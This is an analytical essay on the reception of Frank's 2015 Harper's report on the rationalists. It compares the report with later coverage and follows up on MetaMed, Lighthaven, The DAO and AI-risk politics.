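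Kawoomba's observation about the scene is fair, because Frank passes quickly over the AI argument, and physical details such as Yudkowsky's grimaces are easier to remember than the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But Kawoomba had no evidence about what Harper's readers remembered. ChristianKl expected most of them to forget the whole essay. He suspected that people on LessWrong would find it more hostile than outsiders would, because people tend to see bias in even neutral reports about themselves. He also noticed that Frank had quoted the average IQ of 138 without questioning it. Another commenter enjoyed the essay but judged it a mild setback for MIRI, because the institute needed to persuade computer scientists rather than become well known.

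gwern thought it "could have been much worse". Frank had listed "Roko's basilisk" among the site's jargon but hadn't explained it or dwelt on it. The basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it, and it was an obvious choice for anyone who wanted to make LessWrong look foolish. Frank also said little about freezing heads in the hope of later revival. Another commenter found the essay far more nuanced than a recent article in Slate, and argued that if the community put many people off for the reasons Frank gave, it should work out how to prevent that.

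Several readers liked the essay. One called it the best article yet about the subculture, with "good sardonicism without sneering". People who had attended the workshop, including the atheist who had become a Catholic, recognised themselves in the essay and seemed to enjoy being mentioned. The portrait of Vassar seemed accurate to ESRogs, who had met him and enjoyed the chance to "relive being Vassar'd". ESRogs explained that Vassar tended to deliver monologues that sounded crazy at first but were fascinating. Someone in the same discussion complained that having Vassar as the community's public face was "inevitable if disappointing". These comments suggest that Frank described Vassar well but skewed the picture of the community by choosing him as a guide.

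Another commenter suggested reading the essay as a travelogue, in which the short sentences, quick jumps and odd details are meant to make readers feel as dizzy as Frank did among so many unfamiliar people. On this view, it would be a mistake to expect a review of MIRI's work. This explains a good deal, including why the essay describes eight minutes of mathematics without giving any of the mathematics. But it only partly excuses the essay, because Frank does more than record impressions. He quotes statistics, says what three men believe about capitalism and proposes an alternative, and readers can check all of these as they would in any other report.

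Bensinger recalled telling friends that the essay was "extremely non-charitable" and also "extremely non-uncharitable". When one of them asked whether that made it accurate, he first said yes, then reconsidered and said no.

Some of these reactions were to gwern's shortened text, which dropped the Ethereum scenes at the beginning and end and cut and merged many paragraphs in between. It also left out the section where Frank explains what he wants instead of rule by an elite. When another commenter complained that the style was disjointed, gwern accepted part of the blame. One person found the full essay more affectionate than offensive and recommended reading it first. Kaj Sotala, who had read only the excerpts, thought even those were affectionate.

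The thread produced few factual corrections. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that Ray Kurzweil, whom Frank calls "Google's director of engineering", was one of many people at the company with that title. The error makes Kurzweil, the keynote speaker at the Global Future 2045 congress, sound more powerful within Google than he was, but nothing else in the essay depends on it.

### Frank's reply

Frank joined the discussion himself. His first comment earned 126 points, compared with 47 for gwern's remark that things could have been worse, which suggests that many readers were at least glad to hear from him.

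Frank began by saying that he hadn't written the headlines, but he accepted that readers saw them first and didn't expect anyone to judge his intentions without them. He had especially wanted to give readers enough grounding in a difficult subject for a better-informed debate to follow. He expected that some would be put off, and that others would look further and what had seemed weird would come to seem more normal, as it had for him after months of exposure.

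Much of Frank's material was also cut during editing. He mentioned an outtake on "normal startup culture", about a visit to the TechCrunch Disrupt conference, that was due to appear online the following Monday. Frank said he saw LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR as an important but poorly understood or ignored part of the Bay Area's intellectual life, not as typical of Silicon Valley. The printed essay doesn't make this clear. A commenter called Vulture, who had read all of it, took Frank to be presenting the rationalists as typical of Silicon Valley, with elitism as their main fault and Ethereum as a possible cure. A scene among ordinary start-up founders might have prevented that reading.

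Frank also wrote that he still struggled with "the coexistence of universalism and elitism in the community" and had no wholly satisfying solution. He added that he might be a neoreactionary by the next year, but when someone earnestly warned him against it, he replied that he had been joking. Yudkowsky's plan for a select few to build an AI that would serve everyone is a clear example of this coexistence.

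One reader compared this mixture to the later British Empire, whose rulers believed in a universal morality and in their own special fitness to work it out. Another saw no contradiction, since missionary religions have always believed they had found the right way and wanted everyone to follow it. That reply resolves the logical problem but probably not Frank's concern. His essay is about who gets a say, and missionaries can sincerely want to save everyone without giving converts a say in doctrine.

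Frank's reply also cleared up a misunderstanding with Julia Galef of CFAR, whom he had portrayed in the article. He had called CFAR "overhygienic". Galef was willing to accept "nerdy", "weird in some ways" and "obsessed with productivity", but she responded to "overhygienic" with "What!?" She thought it referred to hand sanitiser, which CFAR encouraged because about forty people were sharing food at close quarters for four days. Other commenters then debated how dangerous germs are. One put the risk of eating dubious leftovers at ten micromorts, a ten-in-a-million chance of death, and ChristianKl asked for the reasoning.

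Frank had meant epistemic hygiene, the habits of thought the rationalists used to try to keep errors out of their beliefs. Galef replied that she might be indignant about that too, but would need more detail first. Her request was reasonable, since the essay gives no example of the fault. The criticism may be related to Frank's view of rationalism as a failure of the imagination. If so, he was suggesting that people who screen their ideas too carefully will miss some good ones. But the screening can't have been very severe, given the interest in new ideas he saw at the workshop.

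### The view from Inkhaven

Frank's essay still had readers in Berkeley more than ten years later. befriendjamin wrote *Call Them Rationalists*, which is undated but was online by April 2026, while attending Inkhaven, a writing residency at Lighthaven. Lighthaven is the rationalist event centre that now occupies the inn where Frank took his CFAR workshop. befriendjamin writes that Frank's report is "widely derided around here" and thinks some of the scorn is deserved because Frank treats the rationalists as a separate kind of people.

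befriendjamin doesn't identify as a rationalist, and is less concerned with whether the portrait is accurate than with why readers believe it. Besides the early confessions, the essay points to Frank's restraint. He knows when to define a term or sketch a biography, and for long stretches he steps aside so that readers can see his subject. By the time he presents Ethereum as an answer to elitism, they are used to trusting him. A newcomer to the subject will therefore find it easy to believe most of what he writes. This helps to explain how the missing survey figures could go unnoticed, since a reader who trusts the narrator has no particular reason to look up the other political answers.

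Frank's remark that LessWrong was "written as if for aliens" struck befriendjamin as mocking but apt. In response, befriendjamin adapted an old joke about the physicist Leo Szilard, in which the aliens are already among us and "call themselves Rationalists". A commenter in 2014 had taken the line as a compliment, saying the site was "definitely written as if for me".

The report of wide derision is one resident's impression of the people around them, and the 2014 discussion was much friendlier. Opinion may have hardened since then, or the people who gather at Lighthaven may differ from those who commented on LessWrong, but there isn't enough evidence in these two sources to tell which.

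## The essay beside other reporting and later events

Frank was early to report on the rationalists, but he was not the first. Slate published David Auerbach's article about Roko's basilisk in July 2014, about half a year before Frank's essay, although Frank had begun his reporting a year earlier. Auerbach wrote that LessWrong's users were "freaked out" by the thought experiment and suggested that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". He did not address how many of them believed in it. Frank barely mentioned the basilisk, and his figures from the 2013 survey gave readers at least a rough idea of who used the site and what they feared.

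In 2021 Cade Metz wrote about Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, in the New York Times. Matthew Yglesias complained in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that Metz seemed uninterested in rationalist ideas or in how far their influence reached. Yglesias summarized the article as a bad syllogism: influential people in Silicon Valley like the blog, the blog has expressed views on race and gender that progressives dislike, so Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. Frank made a similar leap in the other direction when he attributed Thiel's politics to people who had taken Thiel's money.

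Someone who later talked to Metz for a book made a related complaint that Metz's coverage had relied on comparing belief in the singularity to religion. This person said readers needed to know the ideas themselves to understand how they affected the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI companies. Frank's 300 words on the AI argument are open to the same objection, though they include the argument's main steps.

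By 2024, when Andrew Marantz wrote about "A.I. doomsayers" for the New Yorker, the people who feared AI had organised opponents. Marantz described a camp that wanted to slow AI down and a camp of techno-optimists who wanted to speed it up, whereas Frank had mentioned only researchers who disagreed. Marantz also reported Yudkowsky's "p(doom)", his estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, as 99%. He mocked Yudkowsky much as Frank had. Frank described him grimacing, and Marantz mentioned his fedora and "petulant demeanor".

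Writers closer to the subculture made it look less strange. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* places early rationalist writing among other blogs of its time and compares it to the economics blog Marginal Revolution, "but more subcultural". Early rationalist bloggers wrote short treatises on decision theory and liked tidy lists of types. Frank's remark that LessWrong seemed to be written for aliens leaves out this history. He did notice one connection to the wider internet in the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, who had posted on Reddit's forum for HPMoR. *Rat Traps* likens the range of early rationalist writing to that of Swartz's blog.

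The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* bears on Frank's deepest objection, that rationalism was a failure of the imagination. It describes the "postrationalists", former members of the rationalist and neighbouring movements who had become disillusioned with those movements' technocratic outlook. One of them wears the owl of Minerva around his neck and bracelets representing Odin's two ravens. At least some insiders, then, came to find rationalism too narrow, as Frank had. But people who leave a movement are a poor guide to those who stay, and Frank himself had met an imaginative fan of HPMoR. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, the transhumanist at the Atherton party, wanted to build a keyboard for the brain on which people could play different states of consciousness.

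### Harper's returns to the subject

Harper's returned to the rationalists in its March 2026 issue with Sam Kriss's *Child's Play*, subtitled "Tech's new generation and the end of thinking". Kriss had visited San Francisco the previous September. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'* gives the essay's length as 9,000 words. That is about as long as Frank's, but it also covers several young men who have little to do with the rationalists. Roy Lee founded Cluely, whose software tells people what to do. Eric Zhu ran a $20 million venture-capital fund as a teenager, partly from a school bathroom. Donald Boat became briefly famous for getting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to buy him a gaming computer.

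Kriss describes rationalism as a major intellectual movement, a nerdy subculture or a small network of friends, "depending on whom you ask". He writes that rationalists threw out every existing way of gaining knowledge and started again from Bayes's theorem. Using the theorem, he says, they "discovered" in the mid-2000s that a rogue AI might wipe out all life. Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the passage, repeats the word "discovered" in scare quotes.

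The joke is good, but it gets the history wrong. Yudkowsky's institute, friendly AI and Bostrom's paperclip maker all came before the blog posts on rationality, and Frank understood that the posts led readers towards an existing theory of AI. The claim about starting from scratch is also wrong, at least for CFAR, whose teachers relied heavily on Daniel Kahneman's psychology. Frank had called Bayes's theorem a formal version of how people already think, which is much closer to what the workshop taught.

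The passage also goes straight from the theorem to extinction, without explaining why a superintelligent AI would be hostile or whether it would need to be. Frank did explain in his short summary that indifference would be enough.

Kriss, however, had a better story than Frank about the movement's importance. Alexander told him that "in theory" the rationalists hate the AI companies and think they may be destroying the world. But in practice, Kriss writes, the whole industry grew out of the comment section of Alexander's blog. Alexander explained that many of the founders didn't trust anyone else with superintelligence, so they decided to "create it and do it well". According to Kriss, the movement wanted AI handled with care but helped start an arms race.

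The part about the comment section can't be literally true, because DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Alexander started Slate Star Codex in 2013. Alexander's account of the founders' motives is more plausible, though it is one sympathetic observer's view of other people's reasons. It also fits something Frank recorded in 2013 without making much of it. Yudkowsky's plan was to solve the problems of a beneficial AI "and then you want to build one". Someone who accepted the first half of that plan and was more optimistic, or less patient, could easily end up running an AI company.

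The other big change is in the quality that young, ambitious people are supposed to have. At the CFAR workshop, Julia Galef used "agent-y" to describe the modest improvement in reasoning she hoped to see. In Kriss's San Francisco, employers ask job candidates whether they are "mimetic" or "agentic", and investors pay for agency rather than any particular skill. Kriss concluded that being agentic mostly meant "constantly chasing attention online". The similarity between the two words doesn't show that the start-up world got its vocabulary from CFAR. The cult of youth is also older than Kriss's subtitle suggests, since Frank met a teenage venture capitalist in Atherton in 2014.

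Both writers also imitate the futurists around them, and readers can easily mistake the imitation for someone's actual opinion. Frank's 2015 version promises drones, falling prices and a life of ease in which "it won't be a big deal if your job is made obsolete". In Kriss's version, "individual intelligence will mean nothing once we have superhuman AI", and anyone who thinks for a living will be "meat for the coltan mines". When ramimac (2026) posted *Child's Play* on the technology forum Hacker News, one reader took this as Kriss's own view and called it unwise. Another pointed out that Kriss was describing the mood of San Francisco, and the first admitted the mistake. Frank's imitation caused a more lasting problem because he then attributed its optimism to Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky by name.

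Over eleven years, the promised future had gone from comfortable to frightening. Harper's had first introduced the rationalists as a curiosity and now blamed them for an industry. Kriss is also harsher than Frank about individuals. He jokes that Alexander would find it easy to start a suicide cult, which is much more severe than anything Frank wrote about Yudkowsky.

Kriss was not necessarily building on Frank, since two writers for the same magazine could easily have arrived at the same kind of essay independently. The visible traces of Frank's essay are fairly small. The philosopher David Pearce, whom the essay mentions, keeps a copy on his website, Frank gave a podcast interview, and a resident at Inkhaven wrote about him. These traces show that people kept reading the essay, but not that it influenced later reporting.

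### What happened to MetaMed, the inn and Ethereum

On the night of the CFAR party, Michael Vassar told Frank that he was talking to a large health insurer about MetaMed, his medical research company, and hoped to make the biggest convertible-debt offering in the history of finance. He wanted a valuation of pi billion dollars, partly to show Thiel that $500,000 had been too small an investment.

MetaMed had collapsed by 2017. In *Weird Internet Communities*, a hostile forum thread, dubsartur connects the failure with *The Craft Is Not the Community*, an essay published that August by Sarah Constantin, who had worked at MetaMed. Frank had encountered both the craft and the community at the workshop, where the company of like-minded people seemed to matter as much as the lessons. MetaMed's failure is weak evidence about whether the lessons were any good, because most start-ups fail. But it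 also failed at what Vassar had told Frank was its real purpose, which was to send the signal that reason works.

When Frank attended his workshop at the Rose Garden Inn, the rationalists were hotel guests. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, later bought the property. Its head, Oliver Habryka, said in November 2024 that it had paid $16.5 million and spent about $6 million on renovations before opening the site as Lighthaven.

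Funding did not make the rationalists respectable. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, eventually could not use money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, for almost any "rationality community building". This was partly because such funding hurt Moskovitz's reputation.

Ethereum launched on 30 July 2015, a few months later than Frank had expected. At the meetup in February 2014, Jonathan Mohan had said that DAOs were "only a year or two away". That was a good forecast, because in the spring of 2016 a project called The DAO raised ether worth about $150 million. It was an investment fund without managers, whose members would vote on what to finance.

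In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, roughly a third of its total. When a member withdrew money, the contract checked the member's balance, sent the money and only then reduced the balance. The attacker used a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as the money arrived, before the contract reduced the balance. If the balance was 10 units, the contract would send 10, check the balance again, find it still at 10 and send another 10. After thirty rounds the attacker would have 300 units.

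The contract had followed its code exactly, so people had to decide whether this was theft. In July, after weeks of argument, most of the network adopted a new version of Ethereum that moved the money to where its owners could recover it. Others refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the record, and they continued the old version as Ethereum Classic.

The DAO episode counts against Buterin's claim to Frank at Harvard that trusting people and institutions is more naïve than writing our values into code. The DAO's members had done the latter, and they got their money back because developers and other participants stepped in. But the episode also gives Buterin some support, because those who disliked the decision could keep running the system they preferred, which citizens who lose a political argument usually can't do.

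The DAO was a much weaker test of Frank's own hope for a mutual-aid society whose members had equal shares and an equal say. It gave members votes in proportion to the money they put in, so it was closer to a company with shareholders. Frank was right that people would soon build large organisations on Ethereum, and The DAO was the most famous early example. But he had claimed only that the rules "can be made" egalitarian.

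### AI risk after 2015

Frank saw that concern about AI was spreading beyond LessWrong, and cited a tweet by Elon Musk as evidence, but he missed the AI companies. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the same month that Frank went to the mansion in Atherton. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in DeepMind, but in the essay they appear as backers of MetaMed. OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, less than a year after the essay came out, with Musk and Thiel among its backers. Frank had met or written about many of the relevant people, and he asked them about politics, medicine and self-improvement, but few reporters in 2014 would have thought to ask who was paying for neural networks.

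By 2023 the leading companies were discussing MIRI's old worry in public. That May, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short statement called *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year, and thought the world would probably need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most capable systems. This doesn't prove the argument for an intelligence explosion, but it does mean that a reporter could no longer treat the subject as of interest only to a subculture.

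Governments took up AI risk more unevenly. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes an American policy aimed mainly at "dominance" in AI. In December 2025, after Congress would not pass a law to stop the states from regulating AI, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. By March 2026 he had accepted some regulation, on matters such as child safety and the effect of AI on electricity prices. These are ordinary political complaints, unlike the catastrophe in Bostrom's paperclip example. Presidents Biden and Xi had already addressed a narrower question about human control of AI when they met in Lima in November 2024, agreeing that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

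Later events have supported Frank's view that it is a mistake to treat politics as an engineering problem. Presidents, state governments and voters have come to fight over AI, whereas the futurists he was imitating expected politics to lose its relevance and large states to break up like any other monopoly. But Frank did not connect his view to AI. His political worries were about capitalism and elites, and he never asked who would regulate the companies that built the machines.

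Vassar expected a "fairly total cultural transition" between 2020 and 2035 or so. Nearly seven years into that period, the older generation had not become too old or too far behind in technology to hold power, and the president of the United States was eighty. Some very young people did have a great deal of money, but the ones Kriss met were getting it for agency rather than for the argument and reason that Vassar had wanted the new people in charge to value.
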